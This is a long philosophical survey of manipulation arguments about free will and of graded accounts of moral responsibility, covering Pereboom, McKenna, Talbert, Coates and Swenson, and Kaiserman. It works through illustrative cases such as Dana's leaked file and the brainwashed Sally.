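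### Running Pereboom's argument backwards

Most of the replies to Pereboom in the previous section rest on a proposed difference between the manipulated Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Michael McKenna calls these soft-line replies. He thinks they usually succeed only temporarily, because an incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that Plum meets whatever condition he failed to meet before. A hard-line reply instead disputes the claim that the manipulated Plum is not responsible.

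McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, defends such a reply by taking Pereboom's four stories in reverse. He begins with the Plum whom nobody manipulates, who can feel remorse, pride and resentment like anyone else. Neither compatibilists nor incompatibilists can assume an answer to whether this Plum is responsible, since that is what the argument is about. An open-minded person should say that it is not clear that he isn't responsible. Pereboom himself maintains that the stories don't differ in any relevant way. If he is right, the same verdict applies to each earlier story, including the one in which Plum is under remote control.

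Because Pereboom is the one offering an argument, McKenna needs only to raise reasonable doubt about its first premise. He doesn't claim to have shown that the remote-controlled Plum is responsible, so his "hard-line" reply is more modest than its name suggests.

Pereboom replies that someone can be undecided without being convinced that nothing could settle the question. An undecided person should look for clearer cases to learn from, and the remote-controlled Plum may be one. If she is confident that this Plum is not responsible, she should become more confident that the ordinary Plum isn't either. McKenna accepts much of this, including that the neuroscientist case should move her some way towards incompatibilism, but he thinks she must also weigh cases that point the other way.

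One example is a woman who, as a child, watched a parent die slowly while undergoing an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. The experience led her to believe that life should not be wasted, and she has lived by that belief. She did not choose the experience, yet most people would say that she acts freely on the belief. Pereboom admits that having to deny this counts against his view. McKenna adds that our intuitions about responsibility developed among people shaped by their genes and surroundings, not among people whom neuroscientists control by radio, so he trusts our judgement of this woman more than our judgement of the remote-controlled Plum.

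That seems a good reason not to settle the whole question of free will by Plum's case, but it does less to show that Sally is responsible. The woman formed her values in childhood and had no adult character for them to replace. Nomy Arpaly's examples of sudden religious conversion and the birth of a child are closer to what happened to Sally. Mele objects that when people remain responsible after such changes, they do so because they could freely accept or reject them. McKenna thinks that some of these changes bypass any such capacity and that we still hold the people responsible. He is probably right about some cases, though it is hard to think of one in which a kind person becomes a killer overnight.

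McKenna is also willing to concede to Todd that manipulation mitigates blame, but he denies that this refutes compatibilism. He differs here from Frankfurt, who holds that the origin of a person's will makes no difference.

### Manipulating one person or everyone

Latham and Tierney grant, for the sake of argument, that the manipulated Plum has an excuse, so theirs is not a hard-line reply. They want to show that this excuse does not extend to everyone else. We can excuse one manipulated man and go on praising and blaming other people as before. But if determinism is what excuses him, it excuses all of us, and we would have to give up or revise the whole practice. Strawson thought we could not give it up, because ordinary relationships involve being open to resentment and gratitude.

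Pereboom could try to make his stories match in this respect, and Latham and Tierney present him with a dilemma about how to do it:

- He could have neuroscientists manipulate everyone, including one another. Excusing Plum would then mean excusing everybody, so a follower of Strawson can refuse to excuse him.
- He could make Plum the only person whose actions are determined. Plum might then have an excuse, but that would tell us nothing about a world in which everyone's actions are determined.

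Pereboom believes that close relationships could survive without the idea that people deserve blame. Latham and Tierney reply that even on his view these relationships would have to change, and that this change is enough to distinguish determinism from the manipulation of one man.

They also consider manipulation that affects 99.9 per cent of people. They think our practices couldn't accommodate an excuse on that scale either, and they admit they don't know where the threshold lies. On this view, Plum's responsibility depends on how many other people have been manipulated, although his mind and his treatment of White are the same either way. If blame responds to the attitude he showed White, it is odd for the number of other victims to matter. Outside Strawson's approach, the fact that we could not bear to give up blaming people doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

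### Sally's first afternoon

Sally, who turned overnight from a kind woman into a killer, is a harder case than the overworked Beth. Talbert holds that Sally is blameworthy for the contempt she showed George, even though she had no part in acquiring it. Strawson might not have agreed, since he lists "His mind has been systematically perverted" among the pleas that lead us to suspend resentment. Talbert acknowledges that he may take Strawson's idea further than Strawson would have liked.

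Perhaps Sally seems innocent for reasons unrelated to whether she is responsible. Fischer suggests that we notice her lack of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. Other philosophers suspect that our anger at the psychologists distorts our judgement of their victim. De Marco and Cyr point out that we can test this second suggestion against the case of Natalie, whose character changed in a storm. Her case gives us nobody else to be angry with, so if she seems innocent too, the presence of a manipulator can't be the explanation.

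A better reply is that we are thinking of Sally as she was before the change. She would never have hurt anyone, and the psychologists wronged her terribly. But Talbert says we can ask whether it is reasonable to blame the person now in front of us without first deciding whether she is the same person as before. So we can pity the old Sally and still blame the person who killed George.

Talbert also asks what happens if ten years pass. It would be very strange if a brainwashed woman could live an otherwise normal adult life for a decade without ever deserving praise or blame. Mele says that such a person might lack responsibility only "for a time". But it is hard to say what could change, because she could already reflect like an adult on the first morning, and she will review her values later from the standpoint the brainwashers gave her. Perhaps the difference is that after ten years she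 has also learned from friends, mistakes and other people's reactions, none of which the brainwashers supplied. If so, she might become responsible gradually, and Sally could still have an excuse on the first afternoon.

The reverse case is more awkward for the quality-of-will view. Suppose psychologists give Chuck the values that Sally used to have, and he spends the next day doing good deeds. His goodwill is as real as Sally's ill will, so on this view he deserves credit. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to deny that he does. Pity for a victim can't explain that reaction, because giving Chuck credit would do him no harm. Many people seem to care where values came from, at least when the change is sudden and complete. A defender of the view can say that they are wrong to care, but should admit that their reaction counts against the view.

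### How much ill will Dana shows

The threat greatly reduces Dana's blame but doesn't eliminate it. If her dislike led her to give the client's privacy less weight than she would have given anyone else's, that shows some ill will, which the threat doesn't excuse.

The impostor makes Dana believe that sending the file is legitimate, so sending it shows little disregard in itself. She is mostly at fault for not making the phone call. The call was a precaution that protected the client, and she skipped it because she was pleased to think that he was in trouble. If she had forgotten to ring back, she would have shown carelessness but not hostility.

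Nagging gives her a weaker excuse. Eleven calls in two weeks are tiresome, but hardly the kind of strain Strawson had in mind. By Friday she is telling herself that the client deserves it, so in Watson's terms, the caller has seduced her more than overpowered her. Still, her ten refusals show more concern for the client than agreeing on the first call would have.

The implanted urge by itself shows nothing about Dana's attitude to the client. But she could have resisted it, and Talbert notes that a resistible urge doesn't always excuse the person who acts on it. Dana failed to resist because she disliked the client, so she is to blame for that disregard, just as she would be if the urge had arisen naturally.

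Talbert and Mele disagree most sharply if the caller also implants the dislike and removes her concern for clients' secrets. Mele would then excuse her. Talbert holds that if she considers the client's interests and decides they don't matter, the client has good reason to resent her, whatever he may think of the caller.

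## The view that responsibility falls as acting on good reasons gets harder

Coates and Swenson ask mainly how hard it would have been for Dana to keep the file, whereas Mele and Talbert focus on other questions. Fischer and Ravizza's test determines only whether an agent responds to reasons well enough to be responsible at all. Coates and Swenson turn it into a scale, on which an agent is more responsible the better she can recognise reasons and act on them.

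### What it would have taken to get to the airport

Marcia was too depressed to collect you from the airport and Thomas preferred to watch a film, but both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. Marcia knows that her promise is a reason to come, and while apologising she mentions that she has been failing all her friends lately, so she recognises such reasons in a regular way. Like Thomas, she would also have left her apartment if it had caught fire, or if someone credible had phoned to offer her $1,000,000 to go out for an hour.

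It would have taken a smaller change to get Thomas up than Marcia. Thomas would have come if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something duller had been on television. Marcia's depression made her unwilling to do almost anything, so it would probably have taken the fire or the money to get her up.

Coates and Swenson make this more precise with possible worlds, which they borrow from David Lewis's work on counterfactuals. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Two worlds are close when the differences between them are few or minor, so a world with one more blade of grass on a lawn is very close to ours. But some differences matter more than others. Suppose Dan climbs El Capitan without falling. In one alternative he slips and dies, and in another he slips but gravity briefly fails and he floats to the top. The second may share more facts with what actually happened,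 yet the first is closer, because we normally hold the laws of nature fixed. Coates and Swenson admit that they have no complete account of closeness and that we have to judge it as a whole.

For Fischer and Ravizza, it is enough that the agent acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in some possible world where the same process operates, however distant. Coates and Swenson ask how far away the nearest such world is. The further away it is, the less reactive the agent is to reasons, and the less responsible and blameworthy. When they say it was harder for Marcia to keep her promise, they mean that the nearest such world was further away for her, not that stronger causes acted on her. The causal pressure on the two friends could have been the same.

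On this view, how responsible an agent is depends on what we count as part of the process. Coates and Swenson hold Marcia's depression fixed, because depressed reasoning kept her at home, but they let Thomas's laziness vary. If we held his laziness fixed too, he might also need a fire to get him off the couch, and if we let her depression lift a little, she might have come. It seems right to treat them differently, since her depression affects everything she does and his mood was passing. But we have to decide what to hold fixed before we can measure any distances.

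### Recognising fewer reasons

Alexandra and Davis have each robbed a convenience store. She is 14 and he is 37, and both are normally developed for their ages. Each would have called off the robbery on noticing the store's security cameras, and would have noticed them if a camera had been more prominent or if they had paid a little more attention. So they seem about equally reactive to reasons. Coates and Swenson still think Alexandra is less responsible, because she is less receptive to reasons.

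Receptivity can vary in two ways. An agent may recognise a wider or narrower range of reasons. A wine expert, for example, notices considerations in choosing a bottle that most people miss. The reasons she recognises may also form a more or less intelligible pattern. If Larry has little money to spare, we can understand why he thinks a $1,000 ticket to the Super Bowl is too expensive. We would find him harder to understand if he didn't think the same of a $500 ticket, though he would not be as plainly irrational as Eric, who objected to $1,000 but not to $1,001.

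Young teenagers tend to do worse in both respects, because it takes experience to see what matters in a complicated moral situation and to apply moral reasons consistently. They also have trouble controlling their impulses, which reduces their reactivity. Depression also reduces receptivity, since a depressed person may no longer see a sunny day as a reason to go for a walk. Coates and Swenson acknowledge that their examples are simplified, and they don't say how to combine receptivity and reactivity into one overall degree of responsibility.

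The security cameras also raise a doubt about reactivity. Davis would have stopped for fear of being caught, but that shows little about how easily he could have stopped out of concern for the shop assistant. Fischer and Ravizza can ignore the difference if an agent who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. Someone who rejects that claim should ask how far away the nearest possible world is in which Davis acts on a moral reason.

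### Settled preferences and Kaiserman's ratio

Suppose you love cake and eat a slice. You love it so much that things would have to be very different for you to turn it down. On Coates and Swenson's measure you have very little control over eating it, but all this really shows is that you have a firm preference. Alex Kaiserman, who raises this objection, also suggests a repair on their behalf. It compares two distances:

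degree of freedom = distance to the nearest world where the agent chooses otherwise ÷ distance to the nearest world where she chooses otherwise and does so

The second distance can't be smaller than the first, because any world where she chooses otherwise and carries out that choice is also a world where she chooses otherwise. The ratio is 1 if she would have acted otherwise had she chosen to. It approaches 0 as the worlds where she carries out that choice get further away. The distances below are invented because there is no unit for measuring them.

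| Agent | Chooses otherwise | Chooses otherwise and does so | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Thomas | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Marcia | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The ratio correctly ranks the cake lover at 10 as freer than Marcia at 8, while distance alone gives the opposite result, which is absurd. The ratio also fits what depression can be like. Coates and Swenson quote the writer Andrew Solomon, who during a depression struggled to sit up and put his feet on the floor so that he could take a shower, then lay down again and wept because his failure seemed so idiotic. He easily saw the reasons for taking a shower but had difficulty acting on them.

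In other cases the difficulty may come earlier, when a compulsion prevents someone from choosing what she wants to choose. Kaiserman allows for a matching ratio, which compares the nearest world where she wants to choose otherwise with the nearest world where she both wants to and does.

Neither ratio lowers the responsibility of Sally, whose values psychologists replaced overnight. If she had chosen to spare George, she would have spared him, and if she had wanted to choose that, she presumably would have chosen it. Both ratios are therefore 1, however unlikely she was to want to spare him. The repair works by disregarding how firm an agent's desires are, so it also disregards a manipulator's changes to them.

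Luck can also distort the ratio. In a case modelled on one of Kaiserman's, a radio station picks a telephone number at random, offers whoever answers $1,000,000 to come out and collect it, and misses Marcia's number by one digit. In a world that is now very close, say at a distance of 1, she gets the call, chooses to go out and goes. Both distances fall to 1, and her ratio jumps from 0.25 to 1, although her depression is no better. Considering only the reasons she actually had would exclude this world, but Coates and Swenson can't easily make that restriction, because they use the prize and the fire to show that she could have got up at all.

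### Effort, sacrifice and not caring

Perhaps distance is only a rough guide to how hard an act is. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, considers two more familiar senses of difficulty, the effort an act requires and the sacrifice it requires. A near miss by a radio station changes neither the effort nor the sacrifice. An act can also require much of one and little of the other. Marcia needs great effort to get off the couch but gives up nothing she values, whereas refusing a blackmailer may take only one word and lose you your job.

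Nelkin thinks that Coates and Swenson are closer to the truth than their rivals, but she doubts that difficulty can be a matter of distance between worlds. She imagines a third friend who, like Marcia, would come to the airport only for something as drastic as a fire. He sees the reasons for coming and isn't depressed, but he doesn't care about other people. Nelkin allows that his indifference might reduce his blame, but says that this "isn't obviously a case of increased difficulty", since coming would take him no special effort or sacrifice. Hannah Tierney gives a similar example of a husband who would find it very hard to keep his promise to do the shopping because he thinks shopping is beneath him. His difficulty doesn't seem to make him less blameworthy, and Tierney concludes that the quality of an agent's reasons must count separately.

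Boult (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Criticizability*, tries to repair the distance measure. The paper is about how much criticism people deserve for unjustified beliefs, but Boult suspects that the same repair would work for actions. Two fathers each have conclusive evidence that their 13-year-old son smokes, and each still believes that he doesn't. One watched his own father die of lung cancer and finds the truth extremely hard to accept. The other, Ted, has an intellectually lazy character. Ted deserves more criticism, even though it might take equally large changes to get either father to believe the truth.

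Boult looks for the nearest world in which the father would have a justified belief if he cared about having one. For Ted that world is close, because he lacks only the concern. For the traumatised father it may be far away, because he could care a great deal and still lack a justified belief. Similarly, the indifferent friend would have come to the airport if he had cared, while Marcia may have cared and still stayed on the couch.

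This seems right about lazy and indifferent people, but it makes manipulation harder to account for. Sally would have spared George if she had cared about him, so she has no excuse under the conditional. Boult might answer that the repair applies only to people who are indifferent by character, not to those whose indifference comes from a pathology or some outside influence. But difficulty was supposed to explain why manipulation reduces blame, and on this answer we have to identify manipulation as the source of Sally's indifference before we can say how hard it was for her to do the right thing.

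### A less blameworthy Plum

In *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness*, Montminy and Tinney (2018) combine the hard-line and soft-line replies to Pereboom. They argue that the manipulated Plum is blameworthy for killing White, but less so than an unmanipulated Plum, because it is harder for him to do the right thing. They explain this difficulty using Fischer and Ravizza's idea of reasons-responsiveness.

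This is easier to believe than the claim that manipulation makes no difference to Plum's blame. It also gives compatibilists a reply to Todd, who thinks that nothing about determinism could reduce blame without eliminating it. If programming reduces Plum's blame because it makes sparing White harder, the reduction need not depend on determinism. Even if prior causes determined what both Thomas and Marcia did, a much smaller change would have got Thomas to the airport. So determinism doesn't by itself make it hard to do what one should. Coates and Swenson note that their account doesn't presuppose compatibilism, and that incompatibilists who think responsibility requires reasons-responsiveness can also use it.

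But Plum is exactly as selfish in all four of Pereboom's stories, so sparing White may be equally hard in each, in which case the difference in blame disappears. Montminy and Tinney could accept this result and lower the ordinary Plum's blame too. Compatibilism would survive, since he would still deserve some blame. But extreme selfishness would then partly excuse even someone who was never manipulated, and Nelkin's case of the indifferent friend is a reason to doubt that it should.

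### Whether bigots get off lightly

A racist may not see that he has any moral reason to treat everyone equally. If responsibility decreases as receptivity to reasons decreases, his failure to see that reason seems to make him less responsible for what he does, yet racists are among the people we most naturally resent.

Coates and Swenson reply that past receptivity matters as well as present receptivity. Suppose the racist once saw clearly why he should respect people of other races, but repeatedly chose to think hateful thoughts about them until he could no longer see it. He is responsible for losing that ability, so the loss doesn't substantially reduce his responsibility now. They compare him to someone who ties himself to a chair to get out of an obligation. The earlier choices have to lead to the later behaviour "in the right sort of way". Coates and Swenson have no full account of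 what that means, but they think it probably requires that he could have foreseen the result.

Other racists did not blind themselves. Coates and Swenson compare Robert, who lives in the American South before the Civil War, with David, who lives today and has had far more exposure to the reasons for treating people of all races as equals. They think Robert is still blameworthy, but less so than David, and that the same behaviour shows less ill will in him. A follower of Talbert would probably object that Robert's victims face the same contempt as David's and have as much reason to resent it. Coates and Swenson's verdict seems defensible if it concerns only how much blame Robert deserves, not how badly he wronged anyone.

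Their reply also applies to Chuck, who made himself insensitive to moral reasons, so his insensitivity reduces his blame little or not at all. Sally did not cause her own insensitivity, so it can reduce her blame, which explains why she seems less blameworthy than Chuck. But the explanation now depends on the agent's history, and Talbert can ask again whether Chuck was responsible for whatever first attracted him to cruelty.

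Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, rejects this appeal to history. He holds that people are responsible for what they do if and only if they can recognise reasons and act on them at the time. Earlier events matter only because they may have damaged those capacities, or may be evidence that something did. In one of his examples, a man shoots a close friend while delirious from days of drinking and taking barbiturates. The delirium seems to excuse him on Agule's view, though nobody wants to accept that excuse. Agule answers that we need to be careful about which behaviour we are judging. If we blame the man for drugging himself while armed, when he could presumably still respond to reasons, we don't need to treat him as if he could respond to them during the killing. This answer is harder to apply to the racist, whose early hateful thoughts may have seemed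 trivial at the time compared with what he later did.

### Small differences and coarse feelings

Shawn Wang raises a problem about how finely blame can vary. Heru and Henry each steal from Ann, and their thefts are equally wrong, but Heru is slightly less capable than Henry of recognising or acting on moral reasons. Heru therefore seems slightly less responsible. But Ann can't resent him slightly less to match, because human emotions don't register such small differences. She would resent a competent adult more than a young child, but two adults with nearly the same capacity will probably make her equally angry.

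Wang argues against the theory that people are responsible because resentment and similar attitudes towards them are appropriate. If facts about responsibility are more fine-grained than facts about which attitudes are appropriate, the attitudes can't fully explain them. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, defends the theory by arguing that emotions are more fine-grained than Wang thinks. Strawson describes attitudes that lie between resentment and the objective attitude. A parent treats a small child neither as a fully responsible person nor as something merely to be managed, and shifts gradually towards ordinary resentment and gratitude as the child grows up. A therapist may partly suspend resentment towards a patient while still treating him as someone who can change his own behaviour.

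These examples show that there are many stages between full resentment and none. They don't show that Ann could feel the difference between Heru and Henry, since a parent's attitude changes over years and one day's change may be too small to notice. This matters less for Coates and Swenson, because they measure responsibility by an agent's capacities, and nobody's feelings have to match that measurement. Ann's resentment could reflect a precise difference in responsibility only roughly. Still, we have no way to establish that someone's ratio is 0.80 rather than 0.79, and usually we can only rank people.

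### How hard it was for Dana to keep the file

The threat hardly affects Dana's ability to carry out a choice. If she had chosen to keep the file, she would have kept it, so her ratio is 1. But she would have lost her job, which makes refusing difficult in Nelkin's sense of requiring sacrifice, and her ratio doesn't reflect that excuse at all.

The impostor hides the main reason for keeping the file, but he doesn't damage Dana's general capacity to recognise such reasons. She could have uncovered the lie with one phone call, which would have taken little effort and no sacrifice, so she gets little mitigation for failing to check. She would deserve much more mitigation if the impostor had arranged for an accomplice to answer when she rang back, because the truth would have been very hard to discover.

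Refusing probably gets harder with each nagging call. Dana's ten refusals show that she could say no, but they may also have left her with less patience for the eleventh call. If the distances on that Friday were 2 and 3, her ratio would be about 0.67, a modest reduction in responsibility. Someone who found conflict very distressing might deserve a larger reduction for giving in to the same calls.

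If the caller had implanted the dislike and also weakened or removed Dana's concern for clients' secrets, the answer would depend on how much of that concern was left. If she could still see the client's privacy as a reason, but only dimly, Coates and Swenson would reduce her blame without eliminating it, because she did not cause the impairment. If she couldn't see it as a reason at all, she would be like Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, who cannot recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you, and it would be hard to justify blaming her. Coates and Swenson's view therefore falls between Mele's and Talbert's.

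The implanted urge makes it harder for Dana not to send the file, though not impossible. With distances of 2 and 4, her ratio would be 0.5. But Dana never tried to resist, because she disliked the client. She may have been so eager to see him embarrassed that the urge made no difference to her decision. Her ratio would still be 0.5, because it depends on how hard resisting would have been, even if that difficulty played no part in why she sent the file.

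## The view that responsibility is the share of an action that reasons caused

If the implanted urge played no part in Dana's decision, it seems odd to blame her less because the urge would have been hard to resist. Kaiserman thinks responsibility depends on what actually caused an act, not on what the agent could have done instead.

### Back-ups that never operate

Kaiserman argues for this view with variations on Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones, and uses them against Michael Moore, a philosopher of law. In *Mechanical Choices*, Moore holds roughly that a person could have chosen otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to badly enough, and that the stronger that desire would have had to be, the less responsible she is.

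Alan cares more about his diet than about cake, but he eats a slice anyway. A slightly stronger desire to refuse would have stopped him, so Moore would hold him highly responsible. In a second version of the case, a neuroscientist is watching Alan's brain and would make him choose the cake if she saw a strong desire to refuse. She sees none and does nothing. No desire, however strong, would have led Alan to refuse in this version, so on Moore's account he is no longer responsible. But he ate the cake for the same reasons as before, and the neuroscientist had no part in it.

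Moore's account can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a severe compulsion makes Alan eat the cake, and a kinder neuroscientist would cure it at the first sign of a strong desire to refuse. Again she sees no such desire and does nothing. On Moore's account, her presence makes Alan much more responsible, although the compulsion drove him just as it would have in her absence.

Moore considers a repair, based on work by David Lewis and Kadri Vihvelin, that holds Alan's internal make-up fixed when working out what his desire would have led to. This excludes the neuroscientists, who would have had to alter his brain. Kaiserman responds by putting the back-up inside Alan, as a dormant compulsion that only a strong desire to refuse would trigger. Alan eats the cake for his own reasons, and the compulsion never operates. The repair can't exclude the compulsion, because it is part of his make-up,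 yet he seems as responsible as someone without it.

Coates and Swenson reply to cases of this kind with an example in which two people commit murder as a result of identical causal chains, but a neuroscientist is standing by to make sure that one of them goes through with it. The nearest world in which that murderer relents seems much further away, but the two are equally blameworthy. Coates and Swenson argue that, when judging responsibility, we should measure closeness by how much the actual causal chain would have to change for the murderer to respond to a reason to stop, and ignore anything causally isolated from the act.

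This rule should also cover the dormant compulsion, which, like the neuroscientist, plays no part in causing the action. It may even help with the case of the radio station that nearly rang Marcia, since the call it almost made had no effect on her staying at home.

Kaiserman thinks it is unhelpful to build causal facts into the meaning of "could have done otherwise", because opponents already hold that those facts are what make people responsible. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the ability to do otherwise to explain responsibility. It is less damaging to Coates and Swenson, who follow Fischer and Ravizza in starting from the process that actually produced the act. But their account still depends on how that process would have behaved in other circumstances, and Kaiserman tries to avoid relying on such facts.

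### From joint causes to degrees of responsibility

*Reasons‐sensitivity and degrees of free will* (Kaiserman 2020) developed what Kaiserman now calls the contribution account. The account begins with causes that produce an effect together, such as a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm that jointly cause a crash. In the circumstances, the two are sufficient for the crash, but neither is sufficient without the other. A set of causes is minimally sufficient when, as here, it guarantees the effect but would not if any member were missing.

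*Cause and Context* (Kaiserman 2016) explains how joint causes can contribute unequally by comparing them to two people surrounding a tree. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but if she has longer arms, she contributed more to surrounding it. Similarly, the drunkenness didn't cause the crash more than the rain did, though it may have contributed more. Kaiserman's account of responsibility needs only these degrees of contribution. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas 2022) defends the stronger claim that causation itself is a matter of degree, which some philosophers consider an illusion.

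Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, measure a cause's contribution by how close it came to being sufficient by itself:

contribution of a cause = probability of the effect given that cause ÷ sum of the probabilities of the effect given each joint cause in turn

If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18. Contributions to a single causing always add up to 1.

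Kaiserman then asks which causes of an act make the agent responsible for it, and calls these responsibility-grounding causes. A follower of Talbert could say that they are the agent's good or ill will, but Kaiserman says they are reasons to do the act and absences of reasons not to do it. An agent is fully responsible if such causes were enough to produce her act, partly responsible if they produced it only together with other things, and not responsible if they contributed nothing, regardless of how she came to have the reasons.

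An effect can also have several complete sets of causes. In one of Kaiserman's examples, a committee unanimously passes a motion that leads to an employee's injury. One member has two votes, the other three have one each, and three votes are enough to pass the motion. The double vote and any one of the single votes therefore form a minimally sufficient set, and so do the three single votes together. If each member had an even chance of voting in favour, a single vote contributed about 0.42 in a set with the double vote and 0.33 in the set of three single votes.

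When an act has several sets of causes, Kaiserman takes the combined contribution of the responsibility-grounding causes in each set and uses the largest as the agent's degree of responsibility. So if Dana's grudge was enough without the urge to make her send the file, she is fully responsible, even if the urge belonged to another set of causes that was also sufficient.

### Reasons that were absent

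Alan and Betty each eat a slice of cake because they want some. Alan would have refused if someone had poisoned it. Betty would have eaten it even then, because a pathology prevents her from weighing her reasons about food against her other reasons. Betty seems less responsible than Alan, but they acted for the same reason, so it is hard to see how the actual causes of their acts could explain the difference.

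Carolina Sartorio answers in *Causation and Free Will* that absences of reasons can also be causes. Alan ate the cake partly because nobody had poisoned it or threatened to hurt him if he ate it. These absences didn't cause Betty to eat hers, since she would have eaten it anyway, so the two acts have different actual causes.

Randolph Clarke doubts that counting absences as causes fits well with the cases that motivated the view. On some accounts of causation, an absence causes an event only if the missing thing would have prevented the event. If no neuroscientist is present, the absence of poison meets this condition, because Alan would have refused poisoned cake. But suppose a neuroscientist was ready to keep Alan from noticing any poison. Poison would then not have stopped him, so its absence may no longer be a cause. If so, the neuroscientist would have changed the actual causes of Alan's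 act without intervening.

Sartorio accepts something similar about a witness to a robbery who doesn't try to call the police, not knowing that an accomplice would have cut the phone lines at once. She thinks the witness's failure to try didn't cause the police not to be called. She could still distinguish Alan's case, because she requires only that a cause's absence would not have caused the same effect. Poison would have threatened to stop Alan eating the cake, and the neuroscientist would have cancelled the threat, so arguably the poison would not have caused him to eat it. Clarke replies that this requirement is only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't show that the absence of poison was a cause.

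Clarke also asks what makes it true that an absent reason helped cause an act. A natural answer is that the agent had the capacity to notice such a reason and act on it. If so, the contribution account depends on much the same capacities as Coates and Swenson's view, even if it measures responsibility differently.

Betty's case is also a problem for Kaiserman's rule. Because contributions always add up to 1, leaving the absence of poison out of the causes of her act lowers her responsibility only if something other than a reason takes its place. If wanting cake gave her a reason that was sufficient by itself, she would be fully responsible. So Kaiserman has to count her pathology as a cause. Kaiserman acknowledges that whether we treat such factors as causes or as background conditions is crucial. We would also have to decide this for Nelkin's indifferent friend, who would have come to the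 airport only for something as drastic as a fire. If his indifference is a cause, like Betty's pathology, it partly excuses him. The better answer seems to be that it is only background and he is fully responsible, but Kaiserman then needs a principle for treating Betty differently.

### A reason, an absence and an urge

Suppose three things jointly caused Dana to send the file after the caller implanted the urge. The probabilities below are invented.

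| Cause | Probability that Dana sends the file, given this cause | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sending it would embarrass a client she dislikes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Nobody's safety depended on her keeping it | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The implanted urge | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The probabilities add up to 1.5, and dividing each by 1.5 gives its contribution. The embarrassment is a reason to send the file, and the lack of danger is the absence of a reason not to. Together they contributed 0.6, so Dana is responsible to degree 0.6.

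The urge reduces her responsibility because Kaiserman doesn't regard a desire as a reason. Some addicts crave a drug although they know it will give them neither pleasure nor satisfaction. Their craving can make them take it without giving them any reason to. Other addicts take a drug to relieve withdrawal, which is a reason. They are fully responsible if that reason was enough to produce the act in the absence of strong reasons against it. They are still less blameworthy than people who take the drug just to feel good, because what they do is less wrong.

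Suppose the caller's device also made the urge so unpleasant that Dana sent the file to get relief. Her responsibility could rise from 0.6 to 1 because relief is a reason, so the caller would have made her more responsible by making her suffer. She might still be less to blame, but only because sending the file to end suffering is less bad than sending it out of spite.

### Manipulators who supply real reasons

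On this view, a manipulator who gets someone to act by giving her real reasons does not reduce her responsibility. The threat to Dana's job is such a reason, so if it made her send the file, she is fully responsible. The threat reduces her blame only by making the act less wrong. Jacques, who killed himself after his cousin James gave him the best arguments against God's existence, would also be fully responsible for his act, however we judge James.

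James's part in causing the act doesn't reduce Jacques's. Kaiserman gives the example of someone who does something partly because they read Nietzsche twenty years earlier. We can't infer from this how responsible the person is, since the reading may simply have revealed reasons that were then enough to produce the act. But if a brain tumour contributed to a patient's copious writing, or someone helped a passer-by partly because they found a dime in a phone box, that is evidence that the person's reasons were not enough to produce the act.

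The rule is harder to accept for Sally. Kaiserman thinks the view is most plausible if reasons are relative to what the agent values, not to what is actually valuable. Otherwise people who were badly mistaken about morality might escape responsibility. But relative to Sally's new values, she had a reason to kill George. If that reason was enough to produce the killing, the view implies that she is fully responsible, as Talbert and Frankfurt also hold. Threatening someone and replacing her values can both lead her to act on reasons, but a threat appeals to values she already has, while Sally's psychologists changed which facts counted as reasons for her. Anyone who thinks this difference matters will also need something like Mele's historical condition.

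### What caused the deceived Dana's act

Dana would say that she sent the file because a fraud investigator needed it. If reasons are facts, this can't have been her reason. The caller was not an investigator, so there was no such fact to cause her to send it.

One solution is to treat reasons as states of mind, which would make Dana's false belief part of her reason. Clarke points out that someone with a completely insane view of the world could then meet the conditions for acting freely, as long as her beliefs and desires produced her actions in the usual way. He thinks it is at best questionable whether such a person has free will.

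Requiring a fact that supported sending the file would be too strict, because it would reduce the responsibility of everyone who acts on an honest mistake. Such people lack information, which is different from lacking control. Clarke notes that a person can be poorly informed because of outside interference and still be perfectly free to choose between her options.

Kaiserman uses what some philosophers call subjective reasons, which are facts that give the agent evidence of a reason to act, whether or not that reason exists. The fact that the caller sounded like an investigator gave Dana evidence that she should send the file, and it helped cause her to send it. If subjective reasons were enough to produce her act, she was fully responsible for it, and any excuse has to come from her ignorance.

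This view explains why it matters how a false belief is produced. The impostor gives Dana misleading evidence and relies on her reasoning. If he had used a device to implant the same belief without any evidence, he would have bypassed her reasoning, and there might have been no fact that counted as her reason. She would then be less responsible, even though she would have believed the same thing.

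But the contribution account doesn't explain why it matters that Dana failed to ring back. She was supposed to check the caller's identity, but she ignored that requirement, so it didn't cause her to send the file. Clarke similarly says of negligence in general that an agent's capacity to notice a reason can matter to her freedom even if the reason had no effect on what she did. Kaiserman can leave Dana's carelessness to a theory of culpable ignorance, but her culpability under such a theory will probably depend on how easily she could have checked.

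### Where the numbers could come from

We can't repeat Dana's decision a hundred times, with and without the urge, to find the probabilities. We might learn something from how she handles other clients' files or how other people respond to similar urges, but probably only enough for a rough ranking. Even if we knew the probabilities exactly, the formula would still have two problems as a measure of responsibility.

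One problem is that the result depends on how we count causes. Kaiserman notes that a driver's drunkenness contributes less to a crash if we also count the design of the tyres and the slope of the road as causes. For responsibility, the problem arises because there are so many absent reasons. Suppose we split the absence in the table into two, the absence of danger to the client and of danger to his family, and give each a probability of 0.25. The sum is now 1.7, the urge contributes about 0.35, and Dana's responsibility rises from 0.6 to about 0.65. If we kept listing absences of similar weight, she would come close to full responsibility, even though the urge would be no weaker.

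The result also depends on how common the causes are. Beebee and Kaiserman describe a slightly drunk driver who would have been safe in normal weather but crashed in a severe storm. If such storms are very rare, the drunkenness contributed very little, because it was unlikely to lead to a crash by itself.

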